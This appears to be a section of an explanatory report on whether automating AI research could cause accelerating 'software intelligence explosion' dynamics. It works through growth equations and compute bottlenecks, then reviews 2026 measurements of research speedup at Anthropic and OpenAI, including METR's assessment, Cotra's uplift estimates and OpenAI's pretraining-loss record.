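Errors are also more likely to accumulate in long projects. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each stage of a 20-stage project, it has only a 12% chance of completing them all. The real odds may be better because agents can often notice a failure and try again, but this works only for mistakes that show up soon. A poor mixture of training data, for example, may not be noticeable until the training run is nearly over.

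## When automation speeds itself up, 2023–2026

An AI system that can't finish a whole research project can still do large parts of one. How much this speeds up AI progress depends on how much work is left for people, the supply of chips for experiments, and whether each better model brings the next one sooner. Economists and AI researchers have described these relationships with equations. Most adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth, in which research effort produces new technology and existing technology affects how hard the next advance is.

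### From faster work to faster progress

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in AI research, measured by the time it used to take people, and does that part ten times faster. People do the other 20% at their old speed. The whole now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so

labour uplift = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

The labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to equal their output with AI. In this case, Amdahl's law limits it to at most 1/0.2, or 5.

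If computing power for experiments stays the same and labour has an exponent of one half, close to the 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, then

speedup of algorithmic progress = 3.6^0.5 ≈ 1.89

Better algorithms are only one source of better models, because companies also train with more chips. If algorithms supply half of the growth in capabilities and the other half continues as before,

progress multiplier = 0.5 × 1.89 + 0.5 ≈ 1.4

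The progress multiplier is how many times faster capabilities advance with AI's help than without it. Researchers could therefore truthfully report working almost four times as fast while their company's models improved only 1.4 times as fast.

### Closing the loop

A multiplier of 1.4 makes progress 40% faster, but does not by itself make it keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, better AI has to increase research effort faster than improvements become harder to find.

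Let S be the level of AI software. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research work, whether they run twice as many copies of a model or equally many better ones. Let E be all the research effort spent so far. The returns to research, r, are how many times S doubles for each doubling of E. The rest follows in three steps:

1. By the definition of r, S is proportional to E^r, so E is proportional to S^(1/r).
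2. If AI does all the research, the effort added each day is proportional to S.
3. S grows r times as fast, in percentage terms, as E does. The growth rate of E is the effort added each day divided by E, so

growth rate of S ∝ S / S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r)

At r = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, so the tenth doubling takes about a third as long as the first. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into roughly nine times the length of the first, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions typically slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, which turns the curve into an S shape.

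At r = 0.8, AI still improves AI, but each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.84, so the tenth doubling takes almost five times as long as the first. At r = 1, the pace stays constant.

The second step of the derivation requires AI to do all the work. If AI does 80% of it ten times faster, doubling the AI's speed raises the labour uplift from 3.6 to 4.2, a gain of only 17%. If AI does 99% of the work, the same doubling raises the uplift from 9.2 to 16.8, a gain of 83%. Suppose a 1% rise in S brings a rise of ε% in research effort. The condition for acceleration is then

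r × ε > 1

In the 80% example, ε is about 0.29, so r would have to exceed 3.5. With 99%, ε is 0.91, so r would only have to exceed 1.1. An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough only once AI does nearly all the work.

This calculation holds AI's share of the work constant, but better models also take over more tasks. Increasing that share from 80% to 90% would raise the uplift from 3.6 to 5.3. Increases like this could speed up research for years before any self-sustaining loop exists, so a period of acceleration does not prove that r is above 1.

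### An estimate of r for full automation

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden then estimated how large the effect would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks. Extra copies get in each other's way, so 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress by only 2.8 times. Thinking 30 times as fast adds a factor of 5.5, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. Their median estimate is lower,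 at 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

Their estimate of r starts with research on image recognition by Epoch AI and then makes five adjustments.

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| In image recognition, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows smarter models, not just cheaper ones | 2.8 |
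| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Some past gains came from trying methods on larger hardware for the first time | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, and a single judgement can move the result across the threshold. For example, the second row doubles r because they guess that access to smarter models has that much effect. Without this doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6.

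Even at r = 1.2, the acceleration is mild. Davidson and Houlden add an exponent to account for the limited value of parallel work and for fixed computing. At its median of 0.3, each doubling of software speeds up progress by about 3.5% instead of 12%. They also let r fall steadily to zero at an assumed ceiling, 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. If every quantity takes its median value, r drops below 1 after about eight doublings, when the pace has risen by only 16%. Most of the effect comes from the eightfold jump at the start.

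Higher values of r lead to much faster progress. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find roughly a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress within one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. They call the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that their estimate of the ceiling in particular rests on guesswork.

### Measuring the loop while people are still in it

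Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is already. They multiply three quantities:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Based on the relation between training computation and ECI scores, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, efficiency doubles again at the same pace only if research effort also doubles. To sustain that pace, a 4.5-point gain must therefore have the same effect as doubling research effort, or increasing it by about 15% per point.

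Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. If the older model gave no gain, each point would have added 9% to productivity, and the loop would have a little under 0.6 of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only part of research effort. With a labour exponent of one half, fourfold labour would double research effort, and each point would add about 4% to it.

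But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link in the calculation is how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

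A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If every 1% improvement in software led to another 0.56%, and that led to another 0.31% (0.56 × 0.56%), and so on, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. Progress could then be more than twice as fast as without feedback for as long as companies kept adding people and chips, but it would slow down if they stopped.

### Delays and losses between generations

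Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same balance as a reproduction number, much like the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. The fraction χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, integration and training and reaches the next model. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When AI does all the research and capability is defined as the logarithm of S, R is the same as Davidson and Houlden's r.

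Burtsev adds a delay, τ, between an improvement and its use as a better research tool. A small lead then cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, however many chips and researchers a company has. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the lead needs at least ten months to double. In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden let part of each software gain go into shortening training runs. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 57% with this feature and 56% without it. They assume, in effect, that the delay can keep shrinking, so it limits their simulated explosion much less.

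Feedback matters more for distant milestones than for near ones. In Burtsev's baseline without feedback, AI reaches a first milestone after 24 years and a later one after 96. Feedback too weak to amplify itself shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback he tries shortens them to 4.5 and 5. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show that two people could nearly agree about when AI will reach the first milestone and still differ by decades about the second.

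### The shortage of computing power

The most common objection to a software explosion is that experiments run on chips, and AI researchers cannot produce more chips by thinking faster. Whether this stops the feedback loop depends on how well research labour can replace computing power.

In the calculations so far, labour and computing combine by multiplication, each with its own exponent. With exponents of one half, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research effort, however scarce the chips. In another standard formula the two are harder to exchange:

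research effort = 1 / (0.5 / labour + 0.5 / computing)

If computing stays at 1, then 900 times the labour gives slightly less than twice the effort, and even infinite labour only doubles it. Research effort therefore stops growing, so no value of r can sustain an acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which formula is closer to the truth. If companies can easily replace researchers with chips, they should shift towards chips when computing gets cheaper relative to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The data are poor, and researchers don't know whether companies need larger experiments as their frontier models grow. If they do, having more chips may not let them run a larger number of useful experiments.

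Even the more generous formula may be enough to stop the explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first estimated r by counting published papers as the research input. This gave central values above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, all with wide uncertainty. They then tried figures for OpenAI's staff and computing:

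r = growth in efficiency / growth in inputs = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The growth rates are continuous annual rates, and 0.67 is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of computing's share of research spending, which should match its exponent in a competitive market. If computing no longer grows, only labour, with an exponent of about one third, can contribute growth. They therefore divide all their values of r by three, which puts every one below 1.

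Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as frontier training runs, and that companies have never been able to run many more of those, even as their stock of chips grew. They also think post-training research depends less on large experiments. If they had divided by three instead, their final estimate would have been about 0.5, so this adjustment explains much of the difference between the two papers' estimates.

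Researchers' impressions support the smaller reduction. In interviews for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, they estimated that a tenfold cut in computing would slow them by 40%. That implies an exponent for computing of about 0.22, compared with the two-thirds suggested by spending. But these are guesses about having less computing, whereas the explosion would depend on what happens when labour grows hundreds of times while computing stays the same.

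Chips also matter for the final training run, because some improvements give large gains only at large scale. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses experiments that compared a modern transformer with an older LSTM network. To reach the same loss, the transformer needed about 6 times less computation in small runs, and 26 times less when the runs were 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent frontier models gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from training ever larger models with a few good ideas. This source of progress would end if the stock of chips stopped growing.

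That extrapolation covers a factor of about 100,000 in computation, so it could easily be wrong. Ho also attributes much of recent progress to better training data, which may not require larger training runs. Ho's own best guess is that software progress is about tenfold a year, faster than the threefold used in some earlier estimates of r. Putting tenfold into Ho and Whitfill's formula raises r from 0.95 to 2, although dividing that by three lowers it to about 0.67.

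Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for such methods. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

The supply of computing power is unlikely to stay fixed. Worldwide AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push the system over the threshold when the software loop alone is too weak. The economic loop is slower because factories, power supplies and data centres take time to build. Local opposition also ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

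A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill recommend such experiments, as do Cunningham and colleagues, who also suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models have become central to building their successors but does not expect the process to take off. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that takeoff requires a closed loop in which each round brings larger gains and nothing is lost along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

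One source of friction is that agents can automate only narrow research. They are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In post-training, Lambert says, more than 90% of the challenge is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, but AutoML never changed his job.

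In the equations, this is the share of work left to people. If people keep 10% of the work, the labour uplift can't exceed 10, and r hardly matters. Lambert's point is therefore a strong argument against an explosion while it remains true, but the equations can't predict how long that will be. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to easily checked skills, such as programming and mathematics, than to be general.

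Lambert says the "biggest problem" is that thousands of agents are hard to use at once. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 tasks a day to give them. Davidson and Houlden already allow for crowding. With their median exponent of 0.6, 10,000 parallel researchers accomplish as much as about 250 would if they never got in each other's way. Estimates of r also include crowding among human researchers, because the estimates come from periods when the workforce was growing. Lambert's argument lowers r only if AI copies duplicate each other's work more than people do. If the extra duplication reduced the exponent from 0.6 to 0.4, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

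Some evidence suggests that they do. The nine Claude agents in Anthropic's safety experiment soon converged on a few approaches unless people assigned them different directions. METR has also compared what it costs for humans and agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that each 1% gain from human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The agents' cost curve comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how newer or better organised agents would do.

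The last friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert considers this minor by itself, but doubts any company would let AI experiment on its own with billions of dollars' worth of computing.

A loop can continue despite these losses, however. Burtsev's χ accounts for them as the share of each gain that reaches the next model. If half of every gain is lost, χ is 0.5, but R is still 1.5 when a is three times σ. Lambert's conclusion follows only if the losses are large enough to bring R below 1, or if they grow as companies use more agents. He expects them to grow, and Burtsev also allows χ to fall when human review or experiments can't keep up.

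Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, but whether it does depends on the measure. In the simple loop above, S grows linearly only if r = 0.5. The ECI rises by about the same number of points each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, so linear growth on that index means steady exponential growth in efficiency, which corresponds to r = 1. Lambert does not say which measure he means. Progress could be much faster than today's and still fit his prediction, as long as it does not keep accelerating.

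### What the equations imply for each form

Search within a fixed space has almost no feedback. If tuning takes 5% of researchers' time and a program does it instantly, the labour uplift is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A better language model does not improve the list of options, so the next search gives the same uplift as the last.

Program search with model-written candidates has some feedback, since better models write better candidates, but the gains on each target are limited. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt". If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast, and as kernels improve, other parts of training take up most of the training time. AlphaEvolve's target started at only about 5% of Gemini's training time. AIDE² closed a feedback loop around an agent's scaffold, but its ignition test couldn't establish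 whether better agents were better at making further improvements.

The first calculation applies to research execution. If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster, the progress multiplier is about 1.4, and an explosion would require r above 3.5, near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Agents would have a larger effect if they took over the remaining tasks, such as choosing problems and judging results.

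Unattended successor training produces a model without human work, but following a known recipe adds nothing to S. If a company's staff return from a three-month holiday to a stronger model trained this way, the improvement must have come from more chips, more data or methods that the company already had. In Burtsev's terms, this automation can shorten the delay τ, which speeds up amplification if R is above 1, but it can't raise R from 0.8 to 1.1. Unattended training could therefore be a great feat of engineering and still not start an explosion.

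Davidson and Houlden simulate lab-level research, where r determines whether progress accelerates or slows. But a company's software also improves through ideas from outside. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple equations overstate the case for an explosion if progress in one area of software comes from work elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill point out that the estimate of r could instead be too low, because university research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, and counting it would reduce the measured growth in inputs. In either case, an AI that replaced only one company's staff would not speed up the flow of ideas from outside, which would limit its effect just as tasks left to people would.

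Community-level research brings those outside ideas into the loop. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their R is 1.1. Burtsev shows that a network of laboratories can cross the threshold this way even when no member does. Fully automating the community's work would also mean automating the rare inventions that change what is possible, such as a successor to the transformer. In his equations, such an invention raises the ceiling and lowers σ, so a loop that had begun to fade could start amplifying again.

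## Measured acceleration inside AI companies, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish the kind of figures used in these equations. Most measure activity, such as lines of code, experiments or hours of agent time, and only a few measure how quickly the models are improving. Activity is easy to count, but writing eight times as much code does not mean that a company improves its models eight times as fast.

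### Code, agents and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain.

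Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to do it, so the fixes did not save four years of labour. The savings are clearer in other cases. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, a task that normally takes two to three days.

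In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. 龙 (Long) reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's charts, that the amount of text the median researcher's agents produced had grown about 124-fold since December 2025.

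An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends the day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. Success rates are more informative. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successes. These rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include much of the more exploratory research.

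OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its chip supply grew a lot over the same period, so agents don't account for all of the increase. It also expects overall progress to rise less than these counts, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

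An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run. New security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most capable class of models, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips to train other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Anthropic likewise reports having far more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue.

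### What employees think they have gained

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cited METR research showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

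METR (2026) had already concluded in its May review that an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February risk report, provided little evidence. METR found that the sample was small, the response options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

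Employees who sincerely say AI makes them four times as productive can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict standard, a labour uplift of 4, which requires AI to help as much as if staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had such a large effect. An employee who finishes four times as many coding tasks could honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this standard.

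### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the output directly and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

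Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, sharing measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

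The interval covers only statistical uncertainty. Other methods of analysis that METR tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the drop. Earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

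A single large step could also look like a faster trend. Anthropic's largest models belonged to the Opus family until it introduced the larger Mythos family in 2026, and a move to a larger type of model might raise scores once without making later progress faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this explanation defensible for the public models, but not when unreleased models are included. The unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos, and including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fits well.

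METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. At 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The multiplier relative to no AI at all could be a little higher, because the comparison period already included some help from AI.

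Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its general conclusions freely and describe some of what was missing. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public figures are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster, but the claim about why they did rests largely on METR's judgement.

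Anthropic's estimates were similar. The company wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2.

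Some observers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for labour and computing is used in several of these calculations, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, estimates that larger speedup. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the project or seen the redacted material. She derives the labour uplift from the progress multiplier in three steps.

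1. AI has sped up only the algorithms, not the growth in training computation, so algorithms must now be improving more than twice as fast. If they used to supply half of all progress and the other half continues as before, their speedup x must satisfy 0.5x + 0.5 = 2, which gives x = 3. If they used to supply two-thirds, x is 2.5. Cotra arrives at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
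2. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally and multiply together, each with an exponent of one half. Speeding up algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 times through labour alone then takes 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for the growing difficulty, but they are still growing at about the old rate. The uplift therefore has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts it at perhaps 10.

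As an example of the third step, suppose that total research effort, labour and computing combined, had to double each year to keep progress steady, and that AI has put Anthropic three months ahead of its old schedule. Its research problems are now as hard as they would otherwise have been three months later, so it needs 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, times the effort. Because labour has to supply all of the increase, Anthropic needs 1.19², or about 1.4, times as much labour, which raises the range of 4 to 9 to roughly 6 to 13. If Anthropic were a full year ahead, the same assumptions would require 16 to 36 times the labour, so the answer depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the acceleration.

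Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less than this uplift because of crowding.

The estimate is also sensitive to the first two steps. The table doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find and, except in the second row, assumes that half of all progress previously came from algorithms.

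| Assumption | Pace due to AI | Speedup of algorithms | Labour exponent | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubled the pace | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| The same, but algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Pace of 1.9, with 80% of the gain due to AI | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Pace of 1.4, with 80% of the gain due to AI | 1.32 | 1.64 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| AI doubled the pace, and computing matters less | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 4.1 |
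| AI doubled the pace, and computing matters more | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 27 |

The exponent of 0.78 comes from researchers' guesses about how much a cut in computing would slow them, and the exponent of 0.33 comes from how companies divide their research spending. Switching from one to the other changes the estimated uplift more than sixfold. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress supports a lower estimate. He wrote in December that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If they accounted for four-fifths of that growth, algorithms would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the pace of progress, and the uplift would be about 5.

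Cotra also assumes that faster algorithmic progress must have come from more research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks progress sped up partly because it became easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. If a new approach produces larger gains from the same number of experiments, models can improve faster without more research effort. The uplift would then be smaller than Cotra's figure, though Davidson thinks the difference is modest if AI caused most of the acceleration.

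Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that the company's internal models now speed up their work about 12-fold. The agreement is some evidence, because one figure comes from the models' scores and the other from people's experience. But staff estimates were probably too high in March, and there is no sign that people have since become better at judging their own uplift. METR's findings fit a fivefold uplift about as well as a tenfold one.

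If METR is right about the cause, however, its assessment weakens one of the main objections to a software explosion. Under the stricter of the two standard formulas for research effort, even infinite labour can only double the effort when computing is fixed. Yet in most rows of the table, AI alone seems to have more than doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. Davidson therefore says that the doubled pace rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. It does not rule out the version he considers most plausible, in which a shortage of computing starts to slow progress later. The row with a pace of 1.4 is consistent even with the strict formula, which would allow that speedup with about 4.6 times the labour.

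### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI released a different measurement of output. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. The quality of those predictions would then be the natural measure of progress, and Pachocki proposed that companies use it to compare models and set common safety standards.

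The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss in pretraining. Suppose a text consists of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where zero would mean predicting every token correctly with certainty. A later model, which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

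*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further drop in loss takes a larger multiple of the previous computation. Even a steady fall therefore requires computing to grow exponentially.

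The sevenfold figure is large partly because the loss fell slowly in the earlier period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, almost as much as four years of decline on the fitted line, but it then hardly moved for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

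Some of the flat stretch may also be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its newer models would look worse than they were. This could hide progress in 2024, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but does not rule it out.

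Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's record supports this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours, while the loss barely changed. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, arguing that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which makes a model more capable after the loss has been measured.

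The AECI measures finished models, including the effects of post-training, but its results depend on which benchmarks it includes. The loss measures only pretraining, so post-training gains can't inflate it, and OpenAI's sample stayed the same throughout. Progress on both measures accelerated around the same time, which makes a quirk of one measure a less likely explanation, although they describe different companies.

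The loss record provides almost no evidence of how much AI contributed. More chips, larger models, better data and better methods would all lower the loss, whether people or AI were responsible for them. OpenAI wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. That suggests it did not see the 2026 figures as that avalanche.

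### Which forms the data show

The company data clearly show research execution, the third of the six forms. OpenAI defines its research intern in nearly the same way, as a system that people direct on well-defined tasks. The data also show some feedback, because Anthropic's staff use Claude to build the next Claude. The data don't show how far that feedback could go without people or more chips.

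OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Long reports that between January and August, daily output per researcher grew by about 198,000 tokens for code, 159,000 for technical help and review, and 133,000 for launching, monitoring and debugging runs. Deciding what to do, or whether to continue, remained a tiny part of the output. Text volume understates the importance of such decisions, since a short instruction like "stop this run" can save a month of computing. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

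Anthropic's test of research decisions supports the same conclusion. Claude scored 64% on moments that Anthropic had chosen because the researcher was about to make a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could evidently help a researcher avoid some mistakes, but a laboratory that always followed its suggestions would also give up many good decisions.

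AI can provide a large uplift and still depend on people. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 means that the work left to people takes at most a tenth of the time all the work used to take. That tenth could include every choice of problem and every decision to start a large training run. The data therefore can't show that AI could train its successor unattended, which would require it to complete every step with nobody there to correct it. Neither company has published a trial in which AI worked without its staff.

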